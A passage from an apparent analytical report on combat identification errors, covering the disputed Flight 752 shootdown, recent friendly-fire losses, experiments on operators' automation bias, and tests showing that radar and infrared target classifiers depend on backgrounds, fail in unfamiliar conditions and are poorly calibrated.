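Iran and Canada disagree most about how long the misalignment could have gone unnoticed. According to Iran's final report, the crew moved the vehicle 100 metres at 04:54, which introduced the error, and then left the system on standby until 06:07, five minutes before Flight 752 took off. On this account, the crew had little chance to see on the radar that earlier departures appeared in the wrong place.

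The Canadian team doubted that a unit on the highest alert would have sat on standby for more than an hour. They also questioned why such a short move would have misaligned the unit, since these vehicles do not usually need realignment after short moves. They judged that the unit had probably been operating for most of the six hours since its arrival at about midnight. Four airliners took off on similar paths between 04:54 and Flight 752's departure. If the operator had reported any of them, commanders with a correct air picture should have noticed that the reported direction was wrong by more than 90 degrees.

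This reasoning is plausible, but it rests on how such units normally operate. The Government of Canada had no access to the crew or the centre's messages, so it inferred the earlier contacts but could not document them. Its experts also accepted that the error would have been harder to detect if the radar really had been off. The vehicle's recorders could settle the question, but Iran has not given the Canadian team access to them either.

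The lost contact is also disputed. Hajizadeh suggested that jamming or an overloaded network might have blocked the operator's call. The Canadian team found no evidence of jamming and thought overload more likely, but could not confirm that the operator had tried to call. They argued that an outage should have affected other missile units too, and that Iran should have explained why the operator had no backup link. They found nothing to contradict Iran's statement that the operator fired without permission.

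Canada objected more broadly to how Iran assigned responsibility. Iran's investigators excluded most military decisions from their final report and concentrated on the operator. The Canadian team also blamed senior officials for placing missile units on high alert near an open international airport without warning airlines. It criticized Iran for denying for three days that a missile had hit the aircraft and for letting bulldozers clear the crash site before foreign investigators could examine it.

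SBS's *Iran says 'human error' to blame for downing of Ukrainian passenger plane* quoted a senior Ukrainian official who told the news agency AFP after the 2020 report that Iran's explanation was "not particularly credible", because Iran had changed its story too often. Iran's final report later faulted the airline for not following events in the region closely enough. In its formal response, Ukraine rejected the idea that the crew's briefing should have included an American warning against flying over Iran. The US aviation authority had issued that warning two and a half hours before take-off, but it applied to American airlines and Ukraine was not on the distribution list.

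The Iranian and Canadian accounts both have weaknesses. Iran had the best access to the evidence, but it was investigating its own armed forces' mistake, and its civil investigators left much of the military's conduct out of their inquiry. Canada had lost 55 citizens and 30 permanent residents, was preparing to seek reparations, and could examine the military's actions only from outside. Both accounts agree that the display probably showed the wrong direction, that the operator took an airliner for a threat, and that no approval to fire had arrived, so these findings are the most secure.

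### Two losses in 2026

Two more recent cases have no publicly established cause. Shortly after 11 p.m. US Eastern time on 1 March 2026 (2 March in Kuwait), the United States lost three F-15E fighters over Kuwait during the war with Iran. US Central Command said Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake, according to JNS's *Kuwait shot US pilots down in 'apparent friendly fire,' American military says* (2026). All six crew members ejected safely, and Kuwait acknowledged the incident.

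The first reports suggested that ground-based missiles had shot down the jets. The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026) then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles at them. The Journal cited people familiar with the initial incident reports. During the investigation, Central Command declined to discuss whether Kuwaiti aircraft were involved. About a month later, a surface-to-air missile shot down one of the same American pilots over Iran, according to CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down*.

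On 4 December 2026, a US Air Force F-16 was lost near the Strait of Hormuz. An American drone boat rescued the pilot, who had ejected off the coast of Oman. People familiar with the initial review believed that another American fighter had shot the aircraft down, according to *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran* (Gordon, 2026). The Washington Post had earlier cited an official who said that the Pentagon was treating the loss as a likely Iranian missile strike (*‘WSJ’: US probing whether friendly fire downed F-16 near Hormuz*, World Israel News, 2026).

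Iranian accounts conflicted as well. The military command blamed another American F-16, while the semi-official news agency Mehr credited Iranian air defences and then withdrew its report (Newsit, *Συνεχίζεται το μυστήριο με τη συντριβή αμερικανικού F-16 στα Στενά του Ορμούζ*, 2026). In the accounts published on 5 December, investigators had not ruled out friendly fire, hostile fire or mechanical failure (IBTimes UK, *Intercepts Show Iranians Confused Over Who Downed US F-16*, 2026). Central Command said only that the exact cause was under investigation.

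## Experiments on operators who use identification aids

Unlike an inquiry, an experiment can show the same events to people with and without an automated aid and count the mistakes in each group. Psychologists have used this method since the 1990s to study automation bias, which means giving an automated recommendation more weight than its reliability warrants. Most participants were students at desktop computers, so the results are better evidence of how such errors arise than of how often a weapon crew would make them.

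### Wrong advice and missing alerts

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared students flying a simulated aircraft with and without a computer that monitored the instruments. Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, gives the details. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they also watched a map and four gauges. Over eight flights, they had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, by pressing the correct button. Half had the computer aid, which announced events and recommended an action. It failed to announce six events and recommended the wrong action on six others. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail in both ways but the other instruments were always right.

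The table gives the average number of events each group handled correctly. For the group without the aid, the figure in the third row comes from subtracting the first two rows from the total.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| gave correct advice | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| gave no alert | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| gave wrong advice | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
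| all events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, which psychologists call omission errors, while students who had only their instruments missed 0.18. (Skitka's discussion section gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65%, but 2.44 misses in six leave 59%.) The aided students also made commission errors, following wrong advice on an average of 3.92 of six occasions even though the gauges or the map contradicted it. Only one of them never followed the wrong advice, and almost a quarter followed it all six times.

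Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the result as a warning about modern cockpits. But the students with the aid did better overall, because its correct prompts helped them with the other 88 events. They gained about 13 correct responses for every 100 events on which the aid was right, and lost about 52 for every 100 on which it failed. At those rates, the aid would do more harm than good if it failed on more than about 20% of events; in the experiment it failed on 12%. This rough estimate assumes that students would follow a worse aid just as readily. It also counts all errors equally, which is reasonable for monitoring gauges but not for deciding whether to launch a missile.

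The students made these errors even though they underestimated the aid's accuracy, which they put at 82% on average when it was 94%. Those who felt they had handed over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. Students who gave higher estimates of how often the aid was wrong made fewer errors. In the text, Skitka says the opposite, that students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but this does not fit the labels in the table of correlations.

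The results can also be used to calculate how strongly an operator's agreement supports a recommendation. The aid made 88 right recommendations and 6 wrong ones, so the odds that any one of them was right were about 15 to 1. The students acted correctly on 83 of the right ones and followed 3.9 of the wrong ones, so the odds that a recommendation they followed was right were about 21 to 1. The likelihood ratio of a student's agreement was therefore only about 1.4. If a weapon crew behaved this way, a log showing that an operator had confirmed every hostile label would be almost no evidence that the labels were correct.

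### Reminders, training and a second person

In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka tested three remedies: a second crew member, different kinds of training, and a reminder on the display. Forty-eight students worked alone and the rest worked in pairs. Some students learned only that they could check the aid's advice, others learned that they had to, and a third group learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half of the participants, the word "Verify" appeared with every recommendation. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave wrong advice on six.

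Only the training about errors helped, and it reduced only commission errors. Students who received it followed wrong advice on 2.59 of six occasions (43%), compared with 3.84 for those told they could check and 3.31 for those told they must. The "Verify" prompt made no measurable difference. It appeared with every recommendation, so students could not use it to tell which ones to doubt.

Adding a second person did not measurably reduce either error. The average number of missed events was 1.85 of six, or 31%. If two people each missed 31% independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time. With 48 crews of each kind, the experiment would almost certainly have detected an improvement that large, though it could have failed to detect a small one. The two people shared one aid, and either could assume that the aid or the other person was watching the gauges. The co-pilots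 also had to work through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for other duties. A second operator with no other task, or with a different display, might do better.

Professional pilots can make these errors too. Skitka mentions a parallel NASA study in which automation bias persisted among pilots flying in pairs. In an experiment published in 1998, Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried to make pilots more careful by holding them accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they already felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only afterwards, so it may reflect the kind of pilot who feels accountable, and telling a crew to feel accountable might not help.

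Some of those pilots also "remembered" expected cues that had not been there. This finding is relevant to the Vincennes inquiry, in which two more people testified to seeing a military IFF reply that the ship's main system had not recorded for the airliner's track. They could have sincerely remembered a reply that never appeared, in which case their testimony would add no evidence.

### Not looking, or looking and disbelieving

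Operators who follow a wrong label may never have looked at the contrary evidence, or may have seen it and trusted the computer more. Putting the evidence in view helps those who didn't look, but those who saw it need a reason to take it seriously.

To separate the two explanations, Skitka gave students written scenarios that showed both sources. In one, 70 students imagined a smoking aircraft whose computer indicated a fault in the first engine while the gauges indicated one in the second. They made 18 choices about which engine to shut down, each with a stated reliability for the computer and for the gauges. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average was 0.01. Most students chose whichever source was more reliable. A similar scenario about a car, with 69 students, gave an average of −0.01, even though the computer recommended stopping for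 half the students and driving on for the other half.

Skitka concluded that commission errors come mainly from a failure to check. That is plausible, but the scenarios also removed the joystick, the clock and the need to work out how reliable each source was. Any of these changes might have helped.

A crew that sides with its more reliable source in a conflict should also act with less confidence than usual, or look for more evidence if it has time. Suppose the computer is right 90% of the time and the gauges 80%, their errors are independent, and each engine is equally likely to be the faulty one. When they disagree, the odds that the computer is right are (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.8), or 2.25 to 1, which is a probability of 69% rather than the usual 90%.

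### When "unknown" looks like "enemy"

Infantry versions of IFF pose this problem in its simplest form. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarizes a Canadian defence research project on a device with a laser on the rifle and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet. As with aircraft, a target that doesn't reply may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed, and the device reports it as "unknown".

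The probability that an "unknown" target is an enemy again depends on the base rate. If a quarter of friends' transponders fail and no civilians are present, 80% of "unknown" targets are enemies when friends and enemies are equally common, but only 29% when friends outnumber enemies ten to one.

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, who ran experiments on such a device for the project, first had to decide what counts as relying on it too much. They used signal detection theory, which separates how well people distinguish enemies from friends (sensitivity) from how readily they shoot (response bias). Sensitivity is

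*d*′ = *z*(share of enemies shot) − *z*(share of friends shot)

where *z* converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A soldier who shoots 90% of enemies and 10% of friends has a sensitivity of 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56. One who shoots 97% and 25% has almost the same sensitivity, 1.88 + 0.67 = 2.55, but is much readier to fire. The share of enemies among the targets and the costs of the two errors determine the best readiness to fire after an "unknown". Someone readier than this is relying too heavily on "unknown" as a sign of an enemy, and someone less ready is making too little use of it.

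By this measure, participants who did not know the device's reliability had trouble estimating it, so they relied on the device too much or too little. Telling them the true figure led to appropriate reliance. Their trust in the device was related to both how reliable they believed it was and how much they used it, but those two were only weakly related to each other. A soldier may therefore give the correct reliability figure in a classroom test and still misuse the device.

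Neyedli, working with the same group, tested ways of showing the device's reliability on the device itself. Participants distinguished friends from enemies better when the symbol faded and broke up as reliability fell. They also relied on the device more appropriately when one symbol combined reliability and identification than when the two appeared separately. A soldier can easily skip a reading placed beside the label, but will notice the fading when looking at the symbol. The experiment compared ways of showing the device's reliability, not the evidence behind its answer, so it does not support hiding raw evidence behind a fused label.

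A related experiment by the project made the targets' appearance less certain. Participants shot more friends when friends might carry something normally associated with the enemy. When the enemy's distinguishing features became uncertain, participants shot fewer enemies but no more friends. The effects depended on how conspicuous the feature was. For a coalition whose members use unfamiliar equipment, this suggests that teaching soldiers what allies carry would mainly reduce the number of friends mistaken for enemies, while better knowledge of the enemy would mainly reduce the number of enemies who go unrecognized.

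### Old positions on a current map

A map of friendly positions poses the same problem as a transponder, because a missing symbol can mean an enemy or a gap in the data. *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011) tested both kinds of aid in a modified commercial shooting game. Twenty-four volunteers guarded a checkpoint while figures walked past one at a time. Friends and enemies differed in uniform, weapon, walk and whether they were aiming. Each volunteer worked once without an aid, once with an IFF light on the rifle and once with a handheld map showing friends as blue dots.

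Participants shot more enemies and fewer friends with either aid than without one, and neither aid was significantly better than the other. Both aids worked perfectly in this test. A second experiment, with 23 usable participants, delayed the dots on the map by 10 seconds. Participants still shot more than 90% of enemies, but they also shot significantly more friends, and telling them about the delay did not help. The error rate fell again when the map returned to live data, so tiredness does not explain the rise.

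A person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 15 metres in 10 seconds, so a friend could step into view where the map showed nobody. Participants seem to have taken the missing dot as a sign of an enemy. Bryant and Smith describe the change as a bias toward shooting and found no significant drop in sensitivity. But participants shot more friends without a matching increase in enemies shot, which would normally mean that they had become worse at telling the two apart. The sample may have been too small to detect a drop in sensitivity.

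Bryant and Smith's participants received different information from Wang's, which may explain why the warning failed even though Wang found that information about reliability helps. Wang's participants learned how reliable the device was, which they could apply directly to an "unknown". Bryant and Smith's learned only the length of the delay and had to work out how little they could infer from an empty spot on the map. The warned trials also always followed the unwarned ones, so participants may already have settled into a way of using the map. For an IFF system with late replies, like the one on Gettysburg, a notice of how many known friends are currently failing to appear might therefore be more useful than one reading "replies delayed".

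### Showing confidence and showing reasons

A learned classifier can display a confidence score with every label to help operators decide when to doubt it. Tatasciore et al. (2024) found that showing an automated aid's confidence had no net benefit. When confidence was low, people rejected more of the aid's wrong advice but also more of its right advice, and they took longer and reported a higher workload. A low score gives operators a reason to be careful, but it doesn't show which of the low-confidence recommendations are wrong. For example, if 70 of 100 such recommendations are right, and doubt leads users to reject 10 more wrong ones and 10 more right ones, their accuracy doesn't change.

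Greater transparency, meaning a display that shows more of the basis for the aid's advice, did help in the same study. People used the advice more accurately, made correct decisions faster and felt that their workload was lower. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) tested feedback meant to match users' trust to the aid's performance. The feedback did not make people use the aid more accurately or add to the benefit of transparency.

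These findings fit Skitka's scenarios. People do better when they can see the evidence for the decision at hand, while general advice about how much to trust the machine has a weaker and less consistent effect. Wang's result is an exception, perhaps because the device could give only two answers, so one figure contained almost everything a user needed to know about "unknown". A fused air picture can be wrong in many more ways.

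A transparent display still takes time to read. In *From Explainable AI to Human-Centered System Reliability*, Wilchek, Luther and Batarseh (2026) argue that many current methods of explaining AI are designed for study away from the task and are poorly suited to time-critical work. Their paper, from the US Army and Virginia Tech, outlines an alternative for headsets that overlay information on the wearer's view. It is a design perspective, so the benefit to soldiers has not yet been measured.

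### Expecting an attack

The crews of Vincennes and Gettysburg and the operator who shot down Flight 752 all expected an attack. Bryant describes an experiment with 28 Canadian reservists that isolated the influence of this expectation. The reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided whether each soldier they met was a friend, a neutral or an enemy. Before each block of 12 encounters, they read a short briefing that either mentioned a general threat or did not.

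The warning made the reservists report enemies more often but did not significantly improve their detection of real ones. They also misidentified slightly more friends and neutrals as hostile, although this effect was only marginally significant. Clearer cues did improve detection. With 28 participants, the size of the effect is uncertain, but its direction matches the inquiries' findings. A general warning changes how people interpret a contact but provides no information about that particular contact. Acting on a warning can still be right if it reflects a real change in the base rate, as some wartime warnings do.

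The US Navy responded to the loss of Iran Air Flight 655 with a research program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. Its researchers studied how teams in a ship's control room judge unclear contacts under time pressure. Cannon-Bowers and Salas collected much of the work in *Making Decisions Under Stress* (1998). The program developed a prototype display that listed the evidence for and against an assessment of a track, along with the assumptions needed to maintain it. On Vincennes, such a display could have shown the captain the civil IFF reply and the steady climb as evidence against an attacking F-14, without his having to ask anyone. The program also trained teams to pass on important information without being asked and to review their own mistakes after an exercise.

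TADMUS addressed how a false report spreads through a team, which Skitka's experiments with one or two students could not reproduce. But a new display or training course usually changes several things at once, so a team's improvement could come from the contrary evidence, clearer graphics or extra practice.

### Rejecting a good aid

Operators may shoot a friend or let an enemy through if they ignore a reliable aid or trust a bad one. Bryant and Smith's participants made both mistakes more often without an aid. In Skitka's experiment, students without an aid handled 11 fewer of the 88 ordinary events correctly than students with one. Training operators to distrust every recommendation could therefore remove commission errors and still make overall performance worse.

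Frequent false alarms encourage this kind of rejection, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. In the worked example with 4,000 friends per enemy, four out of five hostile reports from a single channel were wrong. A crew might reasonably stop firing on such reports, but ignoring them would be a serious mistake, because one in five would be a real enemy. A display that offers only "accept" or "reject" makes it harder for the crew to hold fire while still investigating.

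Experience with AI also seems to influence whether people rely on it too little or too much. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After giving a first answer, participants could change it in response to advice from a human analyst or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little more knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course could in principle move a sceptical recruit from rejecting AI advice to relying on it too much.

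The participants were members of the public, and a wrong answer harmed nobody, so the experiment cannot show where trained air defenders would fall on this curve. Asking operators for an answer before showing them the label might also reduce their reliance on it, because they would first form a judgement that the label had not influenced and could then see any disagreement. To measure the benefit, researchers would need to compare these operators with a group that saw the label from the start. The method also takes time, and a first answer based on the same faulty radar picture would not be independent of the label.

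### From the laboratory to a crew under attack

The error rates in these experiments are a poor guide to combat for several reasons. In Bryant and Smith's game, a friend and an enemy followed each path, so the two were about equally common. A missing reply or dot was therefore far stronger evidence of an enemy than it would have been in the skies over Iraq in 2003. The instructions also stressed the urgency of stopping every enemy, because the experimenters thought earlier volunteers had been too cautious for fear of shooting friends. With different instructions, the volunteers would probably have shot a different number of friends.

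The aid in Skitka's experiment failed on 12 of every 100 events. An operator of a real system might see no errors for months, and so have less chance to learn what one looks like and more reason to stop checking. This could make automation bias worse in the field, where Hawley saw it in Patriot crews' trust in their system. But trained crews have advantages over students, because they know their sensors, can question one another and may have practised with faulty equipment. Noise, a commander's expectations and fear of being hit could raise or lower the error rate, because a frightened crew may fire too soon or wait too long.

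People who have an aid check other evidence less, and this is the finding most likely to hold outside the laboratory. It appeared among students and professional pilots, and it does not depend on the exact game or display. The effects of particular remedies are less certain. A fading symbol that helped volunteers judge one soldier at a time might go unnoticed among 40 aircraft on a radar screen, and training that reduced errors for an hour might wear off before a deployment ended.

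Bryant's project planned to test its account of soldiers' decisions in a field exercise and considered Bold Quest Plus, held at a Florida air base in July 2008, but cancelled the field test. Exercise organizers are generally reluctant to change their plans for a controlled comparison, and this exercise offered no direct way to measure the relevant decisions. The forward air controllers, who were among the key decision makers, produced no data because they were on the team running the exercise.

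## Tests of learned classifiers that use one sensor

The experimenters in those studies could set how often an aid failed. Developers of a learned classifier have to measure its error rate by running it on images whose correct labels they know, and the result depends heavily on which images they choose. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a network that identified the vehicle correctly in 97% of images from familiar ground but only 23% of images from new ground.

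### From labelled images to a test score

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) produces images from an aircraft by combining echoes from many points along its flight path. For more than 25 years, researchers have tested SAR classifiers mainly on a public dataset, MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition). It contains images of ten types of vehicle, including tanks, armoured carriers, a truck and a bulldozer.

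In Shaya's version of the standard test, each image is 128 pixels square, so the network receives 16,384 brightness values. From these it computes a score for each vehicle type. The training program compares the scores with the correct label, then slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to raise the correct type's score. The program went through the training images 30 times. Shaya held back a tenth of the training images to choose which version of the network to keep, and ran that version once on the test images.

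The 3,671 training images come from a radar pointed 17 degrees below the horizontal, and the 3,203 test images come from one pointed 15 degrees below. The network labelled 99.1% of the test images correctly.

A confusion matrix counts how many objects of each true type received each label, so it shows which mistakes a classifier makes, unlike a single accuracy figure. In this invented example, testers used 100 images of each of three vehicles.

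| True type | Labelled "tank" | Labelled "howitzer" | Labelled "truck" |
|---|---|---|---|
| tank | 92 | 7 | 1 |
| howitzer | 9 | 90 | 1 |
| truck | 2 | 1 | 97 |

The correct labels are on the diagonal, so the accuracy is (92 + 90 + 97) / 300 = 93%. If the tanks and howitzers belong to the enemy and the trucks are civilian, confusing a tank with a howitzer may matter little, but the three mislabelled trucks would be wrongly identified as hostile. How often a "tank" label is right also depends on the base rate. In a district with 100 tanks and 10,000 trucks, only 92 of the classifier's 292 "tank" labels, or 32%, would be right.

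### What MSTAR networks learned from the grass

Sandia National Laboratory collected the MSTAR images in the 1990s. The training and test images differ but show the vehicles in much the same places. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the public images come from a single location.

Shaya traces the discovery of the problem to 2004 and 2005, when Schumacher and colleagues showed that several recognition methods scored highly by exploiting ground that was the same in the training and test sets. In 2018 Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the ground alone, and it identified the vehicle correctly more than 40% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Belloni and colleagues reported in 2021 that hiding the ground from a trained classifier cut its accuracy from 98% to 33%, while hiding the vehicle cut it to 27%.

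Despite the fall to 33%, the vehicle itself holds enough information to identify it. When Shaya trained a new network on images with almost everything except the vehicle blanked out, the network was right 98.5% of the time. Ordinary training does not force a network to use that information.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured how much the vehicle, its radar shadow and the background each contributed to a network's output. They replaced these parts of the image with noise in every combination, and defined a part's contribution as the average change in the network's raw output for the correct vehicle type when that part was restored. In eight networks with test accuracies of 93% to 98%, the background accounted for 27% to 50% of the total contribution. The most accurate network also had the highest background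 share.

Part of the explanation is that the ratio of vehicle brightness to ground brightness differed between vehicle types in the same way in the training and test images. When Li and colleagues evened out this ratio, the background contributed less, but the larger networks could still use the texture of the ground.

Shaya blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of each image, leaving only a border of ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained on these borders still identified the missing vehicle 73.3% of the time.

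*Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020) listed this flaw as one of MSTAR's major defects. It also counted more than 17 versions of the standard test, which makes published scores hard to compare. Five years later, Liu and colleagues found that more than half of the studies in the field still relied on MSTAR.

### A harder dataset with the same weakness

Liu and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, built ATRNet-STAR to replace the MSTAR dataset. A drone imaged 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene, at four downward angles. The dataset has 194,324 images, although Shaya notes that this counts each image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems. Because all the vehicles are civilian, the results show how recognition fails but not how often a classifier would label a civilian truck as hostile.

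The table gives the best accuracy that any of ten methods reached in each of the dataset's tests. Guessing would give 2.5%.

| What differs between training and test images | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| nothing in particular (a random split) | 96.4% |
| radar frequency band | 89.2% |
| polarization of the radar waves | 84.6% |
| downward angle of the radar | 43.1% |
| scene (open ground in training; city, factory and woodland in testing) | 33.6% |
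| side from which the radar views the vehicle | 29.0% |

Most of these tests used fewer training images than the random split, but the smaller training sets cannot explain the worst results. The tests for polarization and downward angle each used 24,361 training images, but their best scores were 84.6% and 43.1%. The effect of weather is largely untested because most flights took place on dry nights with little wind.

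Shaya repeated the blanking experiment on this dataset. Under the random split, a network trained on backgrounds alone was right 63.3% of the time. The position of the blanked square could have revealed which vehicle had been there, but a network given only this position was right 5.2% of the time. Pictures of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly identical, and a random split puts some of them in training and others in testing. The network trained on backgrounds may therefore have succeeded partly by matching a patch of ground to a view of the same patch in the training set.

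Training on the background reduced accuracy in new scenes. The network trained on whole images fell from 96.8% accuracy in familiar scenes to 22.8% in new ones, while the one trained on the vehicle and its immediate surroundings fell from 94.7% to 30.8%. Removing the background thus recovered 8 points of the 74-point drop. Trees and buildings that hide part of a vehicle or add their own echoes probably account for some of the rest.

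Shaya also tested SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 other radar images, whereas the original network was pretrained on photographs. The two were equally accurate on whole images, but SARATR-X was 4 to 6 percentage points more accurate on backgrounds alone, so the radar pretraining had strengthened the shortcut of identifying targets by their backgrounds. If a crew ran both networks and treated their agreement as confirmation, both results could depend on the same background.

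### New distances, new places and camouflage

Infrared classifiers show a similar pattern. In *YOLOatr*, Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on thermal images of four vehicle types at distances of 1 to 2.5 kilometres. The usual measure for detectors, mean average precision (mAP), scores how well they both find and label objects, from 0 to 100. The detector scored 99.6 at the distances it had trained on and 37.7 at 3 kilometres. At 3 kilometres, it scored highest on the larger T-72 tank, at 62.2, and only 16.3 on a pickup truck.

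The dataset has a single minute-long video for each combination of vehicle, distance and time of day, so the easier test used frames from the same videos as the training images. The 99.6 result is therefore evidence of little more than the detector's ability to recognize other frames from videos it had trained on.

Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, tested a detector on infrared drone images from places and cameras absent from its training. It scored 63.3 on familiar collections, 50.8 on a similar new one and 25.6 on one filmed from much lower altitude. Part of that drop reflects the difficulty of the low-altitude collection, since the score there rose only to 52.3 when the team added real infrared images from it to the training data. Unfamiliarity had therefore roughly halved the detector's score on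 that collection.

Partial concealment greatly reduces performance even at close range. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. It scored 86.6 on similar photographs and 56.8 on photographs of vehicles under foliage, netting or special camouflage covers. The camouflaged vehicles were still easy to find in most pictures, but the detector had trouble telling similar types apart once leaves or netting hid their outlines. The two test sets contain different photographs, so camouflage may not explain the whole difference.

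Decoys and disguises exploit the same dependence on appearance. A classifier can assign a type with a high score to any object that has the features it has learned to associate with that type. In *When appearance and motion disagree*, Shapira (2026) used camera detectors that correctly classified undisguised small uncrewed boats in 84% to 96% of cases. Those figures are little evidence of how the detectors would perform on boats whose owners want to mislead the camera. Shapira therefore examines a defence that compares a boat's apparent class with its movement, though an attacker can choose the movement too.

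### Unfamiliar objects in familiar classes

*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) acknowledges that a model in service will inevitably encounter target types that were not in its training data. An ordinary classifier can only assign them to one of the classes it was trained on.

Shaya found a less obvious version of this problem, in which the classifier was trained on images of a vehicle, but none from the angle shown in the test image. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of training images over more angles did not improve accuracy.

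Shaya then tested an incomplete library. A network trained on images of all 40 types at 15 degrees and none at 60 degrees correctly identified 22.4% of the images taken at 60 degrees. Adding 60-degree images of 30 of the types to the training set reduced accuracy on the other ten to 9.0%. The network labeled 89.5% of the images of those ten types as one of the 30, compared with the 75% expected from random guessing. It had apparently learned that an image that looked steeply angled must show one of the 30 types it had trained on at that angle.

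An engineer who checked only those 30 types would see 68.6% accuracy and might conclude that the network performed fairly well. Shaya calls the errors on the missing types confident, but the experiment recorded only the labels the network chose, not the scores that would show its confidence.

### Measuring confidence

The standard measure of a classifier's calibration is the expected calibration error, which *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes as the expected gap between accuracy and confidence. To calculate it, testers sort the images into groups by the classifier's top score:

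calibration error = sum over groups of (images in group / all images) × |share correct − average score|

Suppose a classifier labels 100 test images.

| Top score | Images | Average score | Correct, familiar ground | Correct, new ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.80 | 60 | 0.95 | 54 (90%) | 24 (40%) |
| 0.80 or below | 40 | 0.70 | 24 (60%) | 12 (30%) |

- Familiar ground: 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07
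- New ground: 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.49

Accuracy has fallen from 78% to 36%, but the average score is 0.85 in both places, so an operator who watches only the scores would not notice the drop. Calibration error can also hide errors within a group. If a group scored at 0.90 contains equal numbers of tanks and trucks, and the classifier is right about all of the tanks but only 80% of the trucks, the group's calibration error is zero.

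Errors as large as the one in the example occur in tests. In *Beyond Accuracy*, a 2026 study of networks that classify satellite images, one group's calibration error reached 0.400 under moderately heavy simulated cloud. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites work by Ovadia and colleagues in which calibration worsened under changed conditions even where accuracy partly held up.

### Recalibration

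The most common correction is temperature scaling, in which engineers divide all the raw values by one number, the temperature, before converting them into scores. They choose the temperature whose scores best fit a set of held-back images. With a temperature of 2, the aircraft classifier's raw values of 4, 1 and 0 become 2, 0.5 and 0, and its score for "fighter" drops from 94% to 74%. The ranking of the labels stays the same, so the method can lower the score of a wrong label but cannot correct the label.

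*Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks* (Lee and Kim, 2025) compared three established calibration corrections on MSTAR images. Temperature scaling worked best, while the other two helped little or made calibration worse. With a tenth of the training images, the error of one of the other two was 0.30 or 0.06, depending on one setting.

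MSTAR's training and test conditions differ little, which favours any such correction. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) observes that most research has evaluated new methods under matching conditions. When conditions change, the temperature is still the one fitted to the earlier images. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that temperature scaling helped with mildly degraded images but increased the calibration error by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two most severe levels of degradation. In the satellite study, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), temperature scaling left the error under cloud at 0.403, while a different kind of output layer roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud.

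### Rejecting and abstaining

Another remedy is to let the classifier answer "unknown" when an image is too unlike its training data. Lee and Kim (2024), in *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*, trained networks on five MSTAR vehicle types and tried to reject the other five. One established method measures how far an image's internal features lie from those typical of each known type. It rejected 80% of the unknown vehicles and accepted 85% of the known ones. When Lee and Kim swapped the two sets, the method accepted 86% of the known vehicles but rejected only 9% of the unknown ones. Their modified version rejected 35%.

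*A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) describes AUROC, a common summary of such tests, as the probability that the method rates a known object as more familiar than an unknown one. Swapping the vehicles reduced AUROC from 0.91 to 0.45, slightly worse than chance. Engineers who had tested only the original arrangement would have had no warning of this drop, and they cannot know in advance which unknown vehicles a battlefield will contain.

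In the original arrangement, a stricter method, OpenMax, rejected 97% of the unknown vehicles, but it also rejected about two thirds of the known ones, too many for it to be useful.

Newer methods have not solved the problem. *TriScore* (2026) compares several on small everyday images, with thresholds set to accept 95% of the known objects. On average, three of the better methods accepted 48% to 50% of the unknown ones. Suppose a sensor observes 100 vehicles of known types and 900 of unknown types, as it might in a busy town. A method with these rates would accept 95 of the known vehicles and about 450 of the unknown ones, so 83% of the vehicles it labeled would be of types it had not been trained on.

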